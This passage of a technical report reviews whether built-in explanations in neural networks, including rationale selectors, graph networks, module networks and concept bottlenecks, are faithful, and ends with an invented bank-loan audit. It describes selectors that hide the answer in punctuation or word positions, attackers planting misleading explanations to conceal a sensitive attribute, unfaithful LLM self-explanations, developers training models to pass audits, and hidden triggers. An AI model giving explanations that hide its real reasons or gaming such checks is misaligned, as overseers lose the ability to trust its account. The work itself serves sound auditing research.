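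To show how little the selected words need to mean, researchers had a selector keep a random 10% of each beer review. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, close to a predictor trained on the full text. The full-text predictor scored about 58% on the same fragments, so the researchers concluded that the fragments contained very little sentiment. The 58% may be somewhat too low, since the fragments look unlike the reviews this predictor was trained on. The fragment-trained predictor also did poorly on new reviews, so it may mostly have memorised its training set. Even so, a meaningless selection can earn almost the same reward during training as a good one.

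Liu and colleagues then trained an attacker, a second selector that picks words to make the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor treats a full stop as positive, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review to make the predictor label it positive. The attacker succeeded very often against standard rationale models. A successful attack does not prove that there is a code, because the attacker may have selected real praise from a negative review, such as "nice carbonation".

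Their remedy trains the predictor to give equal probabilities to both classes whenever the attacker made the selection. This could make the predictor unlearn real evidence too, but a simplified calculation shows why the damage is limited. Suppose the predictor receives some phrase $a$ times from the selector, in positive reviews, and $b$ times from the attacker, in negative ones. Its error is lowest if it gives a positive review a probability of

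$$\frac{a \times 1 + b \times 0.5}{a + b}$$

Every review contains a full stop, so the attacker can use it as often as the selector does, and the probability falls to 0.75. A phrase like "wonderful smell" is rarer in negative reviews. With $a = 100$ and $b = 20$, the probability is 0.92, so the selector gets a lower error from real evidence than from punctuation. With the remedy, the attacker succeeded about half the time, as it would against a predictor with no preference.

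Liu and colleagues also compared the selected words with those that people had marked as evidence. On hotel reviews rated for service, the standard model was 97.5% accurate, but people had marked only 34.2% of the words it selected. The remedy raised that share to 46.8%, with accuracy at 97.0%. On beer reviews, agreement with people's markings improved in all nine settings tested, by 0.9 to 9 points of F1. Each text experiment used a single random seed, and overlap with human markings measures plausibility more than faithfulness. Still, the hotel results give good reason not to infer the quality of a rationale from the model's accuracy.

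### Interlocking

The two components can also settle on a poor selection without any code. Suppose a beer review has one sentence about aroma and one about appearance, and the model has to predict the aroma rating. If the selector starts out keeping the appearance sentence, the predictor learns to make the best of it and never learns to interpret the aroma sentence. Switching to the aroma sentence would then increase the error, so the selector doesn't switch. Yu and colleagues call this interlocking, and illustrate it with losses like these:

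| | Predictor tuned to the aroma sentence | Predictor tuned to the appearance sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Selector keeps the aroma sentence | 1 | 10 |
| Selector keeps the appearance sentence | 20 | 2 |

The best outcome is a loss of 1, but at a loss of 2 neither component can improve by changing alone. Letting both adapt gradually doesn't help either. If the selector keeps the aroma sentence with probability $\pi$, and the predictor is always the better of these two for that $\pi$, the loss is

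$$L^*(\pi) = \min\big\{\pi + 20(1 - \pi),\ \ 10\pi + 2(1 - \pi)\big\}$$

This loss is 2 at $\pi = 0$, rises to 7.3 at $\pi = 2/3$, and then falls to 1 at $\pi = 1$. Training that starts at $\pi = 0$ and only moves downhill therefore stays there. Yu and colleagues prove in general that the loss is concave in the selection probabilities. For a fixed predictor, the expected loss is linear in $\pi$, and the minimum of several linear functions is concave, so its local minima lie at the ends.

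Soft attention avoids this under certain assumptions, because its loss is convex and has no such barrier. But the attention weights that minimize the loss may be split between both sentences, possibly with more on the worse one. A2R (attention-to-rationale), a method from Yu and colleagues, combines the two approaches. The selector's probabilities also serve as attention weights for a second predictor, which receives a weighted version of the whole text. Training improves the selector through this second predictor and pushes the two predictors' outputs closer together. After training, A2R discards the attention-based predictor, so the finished model keeps the exclusion guarantee.

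The tests of A2R used beer reviews and provoked interlocking on purpose. One experiment first trained the predictor for up to 20 rounds on only the opening sentence, which is usually about appearance. Another put a comma or full stop before the opening sentence so that the mark matched the rating in 70 to 80% of reviews. The opening sentence was the right evidence in at most 0.5% of the test reviews.

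| | Standard: accuracy | Standard: kept opening sentence | A2R: accuracy | A2R: kept opening sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, mark matches 70% | 84.7% | 12.6% | 85.5% | 12.2% |
| Aroma, mark matches 80% | 83.3% | 99.9% | 85.8% | 29.8% |
| Palate, mark matches 80% | 82.0% | 100.0% | 83.6% | 29.6% |
| Aroma, 20 rounds on opening sentence | 76.8% | 80.5% | 80.0% | 41.5% |
| Palate, 20 rounds on opening sentence | 75.6% | 100.0% | 76.7% | 97.0% |

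In the standard aroma model, a slightly more reliable punctuation mark moved the selection almost entirely to the wrong sentence, yet accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, so a developer watching only accuracy would hardly have noticed. A2R helped in most cases but failed in the last one. A version guided by soft attention alone also failed in that case, so Yu and colleagues suspect that the heavily pretrained predictor no longer gave useful gradients.

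The gains were smaller on the unaltered beer reviews. The F1 score for agreement with human markings rose from 65.9 to 70.0 for aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate, and stayed level for appearance. Yu and colleagues saw signs of natural interlocking in the standard model. Early in training, it often chose sentences about the beer overall instead of its aroma or palate.

### Rationales without the claim

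Overlap with human markings can't establish that a code exists. Holvoet (2025) designed a more direct test in her TU Delft master's thesis, *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*. She used FEVER, a dataset in which a model reads a claim and a Wikipedia passage and decides whether the passage supports or refutes the claim. This task requires knowing the claim. An ordinary BERT classifier was right on 92% of the test examples with the full input and 56% with the passage alone.

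She then trained rationale models with a penalty for selecting any word of the claim. If the predictor relied on the meaning of the selected words, its accuracy should have been little better than 56%. It was 80%, with 10% of the input selected and none of the claim. The selector must have compared the claim with the passage and signaled the verdict through its choice of words.

Holvoet also proposes a "degree of unfaithfulness". It compares the model's own predictor $\phi$ with a predictor $\phi^*$ that never trained with the selector $\psi$ and so can't have learned its code:

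$$u = \text{acc}\big(\phi(x \cdot \psi(x))\big) - \text{acc}\big(\phi^*(x \cdot \psi(x))\big)$$

The table gives the most accurate run of each type on the validation set, with 10% of the input selected.

| | Share of claim selected | Own predictor | Separate predictor | $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Penalty for selecting the claim | 0% | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
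| Training to reduce $u$ | 80% | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

A selector can learn a code when trained with the penalty, and sometimes it learns one without it. Holvoet's ordinary runs differed only in their random seed and in how much text they could select, yet the share of the claim included in the rationale ranged from 2% to 94%. Some of the models that selected only 2 to 4% of the claim were still right on 75 to 77% of the test examples. A buyer therefore can't trust a rationale model just because another copy of the same design passed its tests.

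One claim in the test set said that Papua comprised all of Indonesian New Guinea. An ordinary model selected "comprised all of indonesian new guinea and it was cultured", which looks relevant, but wrongly answered that the passage refuted the claim. A model trained with the penalty selected little except "papua", "guinea" and "indonesia", several of them repeatedly, and answered correctly. Holvoet looked for the code but did not find it. She suspects it lies in the pattern of selected positions, which no one would detect by reading the words.

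To discourage codes, she trained further models to match the output of a separate predictor on the same selection. Over all runs with 10% selected, the average $u$ fell from 0.21 to 0.08. Some of that drop comes directly from the training, which reduced the gap that $u$ measures. The share of the claim selected is more independent evidence, and it stayed between 60% and 98% with this training. In the table, the best of these runs looks worse than the best ordinary run, but that ordinary run happened to be one that selected the claim.

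The measure can err in both directions. The separate predictor was trained on full texts, so it may fail on a faithful rationale because fragments are unfamiliar. This affects the 56% comparison much less, since that classifier was trained on passages without claims. A low $u$ doesn't prove faithfulness either. Suppose the selector classifies a review as negative because of something in one paragraph, but keeps "the battery died" from another. Any predictor will also predict negative from that phrase, so $u$ will be zero even though the battery was not the reason.

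Holvoet tested only one rationale design. On a second dataset, of reading-comprehension questions, models that selected none of the question or answer still did better than guessing. However, all the rationale models performed poorly on this dataset, and the gaps between predictors were small.

### Graph networks that select their own explanation

A graph network processes items (nodes) and the links between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In each layer, every node updates its vector with information from its neighbours, so after a few layers the vector of one carbon atom can contain information about much of the molecule. A self-explainable graph network also marks a subgraph as the reason for its prediction, such as the group of atoms that makes a molecule toxic.

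Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, checked several such networks and found limitations in both the models and the measures of faithfulness. *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) showed that a common objective for explaining graph predictions allows a subgraph that signals the predicted label but is otherwise independent of the input. That paper is about explanations of graph networks in general, but the same loophole underlies the punctuation code. For example, a network could mark an arbitrary carbon atom in toxic molecules and an arbitrary hydrogen atom in harmless ones.

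*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that many networks that select their own subgraph can reach the lowest possible prediction error while giving explanations unrelated to how they infer the labels. An attacker can plant such explanations to hide the use of a sensitive attribute, and they can also emerge in ordinary training. Azzolin and colleagues add that most existing measures of faithfulness can miss them, and propose a new one that marks them as unfaithful. A good score on an older measure is therefore only weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

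Other graph networks explain a whole class with stored prototypes. In *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) masked the highest-weighted prototypes in two such designs, ProtGNN and PGIB, and reported that the predictions hardly changed. They were comparing these designs with their own. Small changes could also mean that the remaining prototypes carried the same evidence.

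### Neural module networks

A rationale model has two components with named jobs, and a neural module network can have many more. It turns a sentence into a program and runs the program step by step. For "All the dogs are black", the program is

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

The `find` module should mark every dog in the picture, `filter` should keep the black ones, and the model should answer "true" if both steps give the same number of dogs. A person can inspect each step's output, so the program reads like an account of the model's reasoning.

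Training usually scores only the final answer, as in rationale models, so it rewards any division of work between modules that produces the right answer. Suppose a picture shows a black dog and a white dog, and `find[dogs]` marks only the black one. If `count` only added up the marks, both counts would be 1 and the model would wrongly answer "true". But if `count` can also use other information about the picture, the model may still correctly answer "false", even though `find` missed a dog and `count` relied on more than the marks.

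In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020), Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues were the first to score each module separately. Earlier work had mostly inspected a few examples. They used NLVR2, where a model decides whether a sentence correctly describes two photographs, and DROP, where it answers questions about a passage. They supplied the correct programs so that mistakes in translating a sentence into a program would not lower the modules' scores.

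For NLVR2, the modules assign a probability to each candidate box in the photograph. Experts drew the correct boxes for every step in 536 examples. A candidate box counted as correct if its probability was above 0.5 and the area it shared with a drawn box was more than half of the area the two covered together. Subramanian and colleagues combined precision and recall into an F1 score for each example and averaged the scores. Because the candidate boxes didn't always fit the drawn ones, the highest possible score was 0.89.

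For DROP, a module spreads its probability over the words of the passage. On 215 questions, people marked the spans $s_1, \dots, s_N$ that each module should have found, and the score was

$$I = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_{j \in s_i} p_j$$

Lower scores are better. A module that puts 0.9 of its probability on a single correct span scores 0.11 with natural logarithms. With two correct spans, even a perfect module scores 1.39, because it has to split its probability evenly between them. The scores are therefore useful for comparing models on the same questions, but a value such as 6.5 is hard to interpret by itself.

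### How one module absorbed another's work

On NLVR2, the design of `count` made a large difference. The most flexible version computed a weighted sum of the boxes' visual features and passed it through small neural networks, so it could learn to recognise objects itself. A second version only added up the probabilities that `find` and `filter` assigned to the boxes. This forces those two modules to produce accurate probabilities, but it counts overlapping boxes twice, and 20 boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to one object that isn't there. A third version, with fewer than 300 parameters, learned to discount overlaps and unlikely boxes without access to the visual features.

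| | Accuracy | All modules (F1) | `find` | `filter` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same encoder, no modules | 71.7% | | | |
| Flexible `count` | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| `count` that adds probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| `count` that discounts overlaps | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| … with isolated words | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| … with pretrained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
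| … with both | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The most accurate module network had by far the lowest module score. In one example, its `find` module gave meaningless probabilities to most boxes, but its `count` module still returned the correct number, three.

The encoder also let one module do another's job. In "red car", its vector for "car" can include the information that the car is red, so `find[car]` may learn to mark only red cars and leave `filter[red]` with nothing to do. In one test example, `find[llamas]` marked none of the llamas in the picture, probably because the sentence was about llamas eating and the ones in the picture weren't. To fix this, before encoding the sentence, Subramanian and colleagues blanked out the words that a module wasn't supposed to use. They also pretrained `find` and `filter` on another dataset with labelled objects and questions such as "Are there any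 red cars?"

The two changes together raised the score to 0.47 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points compared with the flexible `count`. That is a small loss for a fourfold improvement, but 0.47 is only about half of the attainable 0.89. The modules did much better with common objects; `find[dogs]` averaged 0.71, while `find` scored 0.05 on safety pins. The `relocate` module, which moves from one object to a related one, scored 0.27 with the flexible `count` and 0.21 in the final model. It often has to find very small objects.

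The results on DROP were similar, but with almost no trade-off. Directly supervising the modules that find numbers and dates improved the average module score from 11.2 to 6.5 (lower is better), and the F1 score for the answers rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. It also improved modules that it didn't target, including `find` and `filter`.

When Subramanian and colleagues removed the sorting and comparison modules, the remaining ones became less faithful, and the module score worsened from 6.5 to 8.4 (lower is better). Without a module for picking the largest number, for example, `find[touchdown]` has to pick out the longest touchdown by itself. Faithfulness also suffered when the model included a module that bypassed the program and took the answer straight from the encoder. In models that learned the programs without examples, removing that module improved the module score from 9.5 to 6.9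 but lowered the answer F1 from 63.5 to 60.8.

Whether faithful modules also generalise better seems to depend on the task. On NLVR2, they didn't cope better with new combinations of steps, and the least faithful model tended to do best. On DROP, Subramanian and colleagues trained a model on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested it on minimums and "less than". Supervising the modules raised its F1 from 32.3 to 78.3.

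The module scores measure whether each output is what a person would expect, not whether the model used it. A network with the flexible `count` could mark every dog correctly and still get its answer from other information, because the vectors that `count` adds up may already contain information about the whole picture. To check this, a tester could take one dog that `find` marked correctly, set its probability to zero, and run the rest of the program again. The `count` that adds probabilities must then return a lower number. If the flexible `count` returned the same number as before, that dog's mark did not contribute to the answer.

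## Criteria for trusting a built-in explanation, and the order in which to apply them

Anyone deciding whether to rely on a built-in module has to choose which tests to run and how much weight to give each result. No agreed standard exists, but several groups have proposed rules. The early rules mainly cover what counts as a fair test, and many of the recent ones cover how much one can claim from a result.

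### Interpretability as a claim to verify

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that designers have to prove. They want built-in explanations to be tested in the same way as explanations computed after training. Attention shows why, since researchers had described it as inherently interpretable before the 2019 experiments cast doubt on that description.

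They also want to keep human approval out of faithfulness tests. People can't judge whether an explanation matches the model's computation, because if they understood the computation, they wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing explanations with evidence people marked has a similar problem, because when a model is wrong, it may have used something no person would mark, and a faithful explanation should show that.

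Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions does not test whether the explanations reflect how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

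The rule against human judgement needs an exception for named concepts, because someone has to look at the x-rays to check whether a score labelled "bone spur" detects bone spurs. This check doesn't show whether the model uses the score.

Jacovi and Goldberg spelled out three assumptions behind the existing tests so that researchers could discuss whether those assumptions hold. This report adds the counterexamples in the last column.

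| Assumption | Tests that rely on it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way | Training a second model with the same predictions and a different explanation | Two programs can sort a list by different methods and always return the same result |
| A model treats similar inputs alike only if its reasoning is similar | Small changes to the input | A review that loses the word "dreadful" may stay negative because of "boring" |
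| Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently | Deleting the highest-ranked words | In "not good", neither word has its effect without the other |

The sorting programs are a problem for tests like Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary. A good explanation method should describe the two programs differently, but under the first assumption this would count as a failure. A tester who trains a second model therefore needs some evidence that it reasons like the original. Without that evidence, the tester can only draw the weaker conclusion that the predictions alone don't determine the explanation.

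Jacovi and Goldberg's last proposal is to grade how faithful a method is instead of passing or failing it. An explanation is simpler than the computation it describes, so it will be wrong for some inputs. If one such input is enough to fail a method, every method fails and nobody learns which are good enough to use. They suggest grading by model and task, or by region of the input, but leave the scale for others to work out.

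### Alternatives to both established approaches

In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen and colleagues reject both built-in and after-the-fact explanations in their current forms. They object that built-in modules cover only part of a network, and that firms assessing loans or insurance risks usually lack the staff to design their own interpretable networks. These firms can use either a basic model such as a decision tree, which is often less accurate, or an off-the-shelf network that they explain afterwards.

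Madsen and colleagues object to post-hoc explanation because researchers keep proposing methods and then refuting them. Methods that rank the importance of words often disagree with each other. Probes, small classifiers trained to find a property such as part of speech in the hidden states, can do as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. Madsen and colleagues argue that because none of these methods comes with a guarantee, nobody would recognise a faithful one if it appeared.

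They describe three alternatives, all of which train an otherwise ordinary network to be explainable.

One option is to train the predictor so that a chosen explanation method becomes faithful to it. If a second network produces the explanations and is trained jointly with the predictor, it often learns to encode the answer in them, much like the selector that kept a comma for positive reviews. Training the two networks separately prevents this, but the explainer can still fail on unfamiliar inputs.

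Another approach is to make faithfulness easy to measure. The model is trained on many texts with missing words, so such texts are familiar to it when testers delete words. This removes one of the main limits of masking tests, and it has worked with general-purpose language models such as RoBERTa and GPT-2. Testers can then search for the explanation with the best score. The search takes a lot of computation, because even a 20-word sentence has about a million possible selections of words, and its result is reliable only to the extent that deleting words measures their importance.

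The last alternative is for a model to explain itself in words, as chatbots already do. Madsen and colleagues knew of no way to make such explanations faithful. The training examples for these explanations come from people, who can't see the model's computation.

More recent work mostly supports this warning. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that a model's statements about its own state could change with the wording around a task even when the task's state did not. The paper recommends inserting an irrelevant message such as "calibration complete" and checking whether the model's reported confidence changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models can give contradictory explanations when someone rephrases the question, though targeted training can fix some failures.

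The problem is also hard to measure. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that deletion tests are poorly suited to these explanations, because removing a comma can change a language model's output. A model can also answer the same question differently on two runs, so the assumption that equal predictions mean equal reasoning is hard to apply.

### How much of the model an explanation must cover

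*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) proposes a test for the whole model. The model's designer must divide it into parts and state, with evidence, what each part does. The designer must then explain each way the parts combine, also with evidence, until the explanation reaches from the inputs to the output. For example, if one part computes the risk from age and another the risk from blood pressure, the designer must also show whether the model adds the two risks or multiplies them.

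Merry and colleagues give the example of PREDICT, a heart-disease risk model that about a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use. They explain each of its 12 predictors, then four groups of predictors, such as demographics and test results, and finally the formula that turns the total into a five-year risk. The model also has three interaction terms. A regression with 10,000 inputs would probably fail because, although each coefficient is easy to explain, most people would learn nothing useful from "all 10,000 add up".

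Most networks with a built-in module would not meet Merry and colleagues' condition, since nobody can explain every part of the encoder. Even a small dense network with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output has 336 connections, and so about $10^{101}$ subsets of connections to examine. Failing to meet the condition does not prove that a model is unexplainable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

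Their standard of evidence is less strict than it appears, because evidence counts if the intended audience accepts the method behind it. Human approval could then count as evidence again. A statistician can check a derivation, but a patient's acceptance shows only that the explanation is plausible.

A designer can also remove the unreadable parts. Pinto and Paquette (2025), in *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, built a network that detects students who guess or extract answers from a maths tutoring program. It looks for short patterns of actions, such as asking for help and then entering two wrong answers, and has no learned weights outside those patterns when in use. Training pushes each weight towards 0 or 1, so people can read it as "absent" or "present". The network needs no encoder because experts had already defined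 its input features, such as reusing an answer elsewhere in the problem, but a network that reads x-rays has no such list to start from.

### What the readout must determine

People often say they understand a model if they can predict its output. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, consider this necessary but not enough. It is also impossible to check in full, since there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels. They therefore look for a much smaller set of variables $Z$ that meets the condition

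$$I(Y; X \mid Z) = 0$$

where $X$ is the input and $Y$ the output. Once someone knows $Z$, the input gives no further information about the output, so it is enough to understand the step from $Z$ to $Y$.

For a concept bottleneck, the result depends on whether $Z$ stands for the exact scores or the yes-or-no answers that people read from them. If $Z$ stands for the exact scores, any bottleneck without a bypass passes, including the one whose red-wing score also encoded the species. That model fails if $Z$ stands for the yes-or-no answers, so a tester has to say which of the two the claim is about.

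Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) address the meaning of the scores in a later paper, *The Standard Interpretable Model*. They require that the user and the model agree on each concept, that the concepts determine the output, and that the rule connecting concepts to output is simple enough for the user to follow. They check a concept by the direction in which its score changes. If an edit makes an apple look larger to the user, the model's score for size must rise.

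Edits that change only the concept would not reveal the leak in the red-wing score, because recolouring the wing might correctly raise the score for both species. But if an edit makes the wing slightly redder and also turns species B into species A, the score should rise but will probably fall from 0.9 towards 0.7. A tester should therefore include edits that change other features at the same time.

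Barbiero and colleagues also point out that a training penalty only encourages these properties, while an architecture can guarantee them even on unfamiliar inputs. An architecture can rule out a bypass, but it is harder to see how it could guarantee that a learned score matches what a radiologist means by "bone spur".

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish claims by the evidence they need. For a model that decides on loans, records are enough to show that refused applicants tend to have high scores for missed payments. Showing that a higher score causes more refusals requires changing the score. The claim that a particular applicant would have been approved without the missed payment is stronger still, because it concerns a single case and depends on what else stays fixed.

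Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims about model internals in 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence. They acknowledge that this estimate depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes". They also object to the conditions in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* because the link between breaking a condition and a practical failure is unclear, and because looking only for human concepts may miss what the model uses.

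Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that authors should say whether a claim is causal, how the experiment supports it and which assumptions it needs. Authors should also test at least one assumption and explain what changes if it fails. None of the ten papers they audited had a section on such assumptions, nor did any of the 30 papers in a second audit. However, the coders in the second audit worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could have missed a discussion in the main text.

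*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that an explanation should be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict new behaviour. In its example, a translation model has a unit that is active whenever a sentence mentions a male doctor. If every doctor in the training data is male, the unit could stand for "doctor" or for "male". The two readings make the same predictions until someone tests the model on a sentence about a female doctor or a man with another job. Lee and colleagues rate attention as failing all three criteria and concept bottlenecks as failing on prediction. These ratings are judgements from a position paper, not measurements.

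Two further proposals guard against misleadingly good results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which standard methods found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Explanation methods can likewise produce plausible results for networks with random weights, so a tester should run the same test on an untrained network. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, warn against relying on agreement between methods, since they can all be wrong in the same way. They want each method to give consistent results on its own before its agreement with others counts.

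### An order of work

The following order combines these proposals with the experiments on attention, copy gates, prototypes, concepts and rationales, and is not prescribed by any single publication.

| Test | Result that supports trust | Result that counts against it | Common misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the exact claim | It names a readout, a range of inputs and a result that would refute it | The seller claims only that the model is "transparent" | Taking a precise claim for a true one |
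| 2. Trace every route around the module | There is none, or closing it changes almost no decisions of the kind that matter | Closing it changes many of them | Assuming that people can read everything that passes through the module |
| 3. Compare the readout with behaviour | Inputs with the same readout get the same output | Their outputs differ, or "new" wording turns out to be in the source | Taking a correlation for a cause |
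| 4. Intervene on the readout | The output changes by the predicted amount, for edits within the normal range | It doesn't change, or changes the wrong way | Concluding that the value also has the right name |
| 5. Vary seeds and inputs | The main reason survives retraining and irrelevant edits, but responds to relevant ones | It changes with the random seed or with invisible noise | Praising a readout that never changes, or assuming that two seeds must reason alike |
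| 6. Measure hidden information | A score gives no more information about other attributes than the true concept does | Entering correct values makes predictions worse | Ignoring a bypass because leakage is low, or counting honest uncertainty as leakage |
| 7. Check each named part | Independent labels match each part far better than guessing would | One part is near chance behind a good average | Inferring good parts from an accurate final answer |
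| 8. Establish who trained the model and on what | An outsider can inspect the data, choose the test cases and retrain the model | The seller chose the cases, the labels or the pictures | Assuming that an honest seller can't have a misleading model |

The claim comes first because it determines which other tests matter. Tracing the routes takes little more than a description of the architecture, and an open bypass changes how to interpret the results of every later test. Labelling comes late because it takes the most human work. A buyer should ask about the training data on the first day, since the answer may take weeks. If the developer gains from a good result, the buyer should then repeat the earlier tests on cases the developer hasn't seen.

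### An invented loan model

Suppose a bank buys a model that reads an applicant's account history. The encoder computes four concept scores between 0 and 1, for heavy debt ($d$), missed payments ($m$), low savings ($s$) and unstable income ($u$). The predictor then computes

$$z = -4 + 2d + 2.5m + 1.5s + u + r$$

and $\sigma(z)$ is the estimated probability of default. The bank refuses anyone above 20%. The term $r$ comes straight from the encoder's hidden state and does not appear on the screen.

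One applicant has scores of 0.6 for debt, 0.2 for missed payments, 0.4 for savings and 0.3 for income, with $r = 0.5$. This gives $z = -0.9$ and a probability of 28.9%, so the bank refuses a loan and gives heavy debt as the main reason. With $r = 0$, the probability would have been 19.8% and the bank would have approved the loan.

The seller claims in its brochure that four financial factors explain every decision. The bank restates this as a testable claim: the four scores are enough to produce each refusal, and each score measures the factor it is named after.

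The bank next sets $r$ to 0, its average value, for 10,000 past applications, of which the model would refuse 2,000. This changes 510 decisions, or 5.1%. Of these, 360 are refusals that become approvals, so the four scores fail to account for 18% of refusals. The unedited model also gives different decisions to 20 of 400 pairs of applicants whose scores differ by at most 0.01, which also suggests that the scores don't fully account for its decisions.

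Lowering the debt score from 0.6 to 0.1 lowers $z$ by exactly 1, as the formula requires. This would happen even if the score had nothing to do with debt, so the bank also edits the account histories. Removing a loan repayment lowers the debt score in 190 of 200 histories, which is much better evidence that the score is named correctly.

The seller retrains the model with five random seeds. Any two versions agree on about 97% of decisions, but they give the same main reason for only 85% of the refusals they share. Most of the disagreements involve unstable income. Changing the spelling of shop names moves no score by more than 0.02.

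To look for hidden information, the bank calculates the actual variation in each applicant's income and compares applicants from two districts whose incomes varied equally. Their average score for unstable income is 0.15 in one district and 0.35 in the other. The difference adds 0.2 to $z$, which is enough to raise an applicant's estimated risk from 18.2% to 21.4% and turn an approval into a refusal.

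Bank staff then label 500 applications by hand. The model's labels match theirs in 98% of cases for missed payments, 96% for debt and 91% for savings, all far better than guessing. For unstable income they match in 74% of cases, but 70% of applicants have a stable income, so a model that always answered "stable" would do almost as well. The 4-point difference is about the same as the margin of error for 500 cases.

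The training records suggest two reasons. Account data supplied the labels for the other three concepts, while a language model estimated income stability from transaction descriptions. The seller had also trained its model on another lender's customers.

The bank now sets $u$ to its average as well as $r$, and grades the refusals by what they depend on.

| Refusals | Number | Support for the displayed explanation |
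|---|---|---|
| Debt, missed payments and savings are enough | 1,400 | Good |
| Also need the score for unstable income | 240 | Weak, because the score barely tracks income and varies by district |
| Need the hidden term $r$ | 360 | None for the claim that the four factors are enough |

This grades faithfulness by region of the input, as Jacovi and Goldberg suggested. The table is more useful to the bank than a fair summary such as "faithful for 70% of refusals", because the bank can place each applicant in a row. The applicant with the 28.9% risk belongs in the last row. The displayed reason leaves out a term without which the bank would have said yes, though it isn't exactly false, since much less debt would also have led to an approval.

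### How the standard depends on the use

For debugging, a doubtful explanation can still be useful. Madsen and colleagues cite a hospital that needed people to enter patient data but accepted only candidates with programming experience, and a hiring process for clerks that rejected anyone who didn't mention floor-buffing. No standard fairness measure would have covered either rule. An explanation that revealed such a rule would be valuable even if several others were false leads, because a developer can check each one.

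Schuster and Boge argue that debugging needs more faithful detail than a user needs when deciding whether to trust a prediction. Developers can still tolerate false leads, since they want detail and can discard some of it. In the loan model, the gap between districts is the most useful finding, even though it makes the income score unfit to show to customers.

The legal reason for a decision has to be true of the individual case, so reasons that are accurate on average are not enough. The bank could defend the displayed reasons for the 1,400 refusals in the first row. For the other 600, it would need a person to decide, or a new version of the model without $r$ and the income score. Removing them may make the model less accurate, and the bank can measure by how much before choosing.

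The evidence needed for a reason also depends on its wording. To say "Your debt contributed to the refusal", the bank needs only the formula and evidence that the score tracks debt. "You would have been approved with less debt" is a claim about what would have happened to this applicant. The bank has to test it by editing the account history and running the whole model again, because paying off a loan might lower the debt score and also reduce savings or change $r$. Merry and colleagues would let the bank give the applicant a plain statement and keep the technical evidence for someone able to check it, which is sensible as long as somebody does check it.

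An audit needs the strictest standard when the developer has an interest in the result. A developer who knows the tests can train a model to pass them, and high accuracy may not rule out a misleading explanation, since bird classifiers with car prototypes kept most of their accuracy. The auditor should choose the cases after the developer has fixed the model, obtain separate labels, and search for failures as well as sampling ordinary cases. The list of assumptions that Lin and Liu ask for would be a good place to start the search.

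Random samples still help with ordinary errors. If 1% of explanations were wrong, the chance of finding no error in 300 random cases would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

so 300 cases without an error are fairly strong evidence that the rate is below 1%. They are very weak evidence against a hidden trigger that affects one application in 100,000. To look for that, the auditor needs the model's weights and the training data. If the developer withholds them, the auditor can grade only the model's behaviour on the cases tested, and should not certify the explanation as an account of how the model works.
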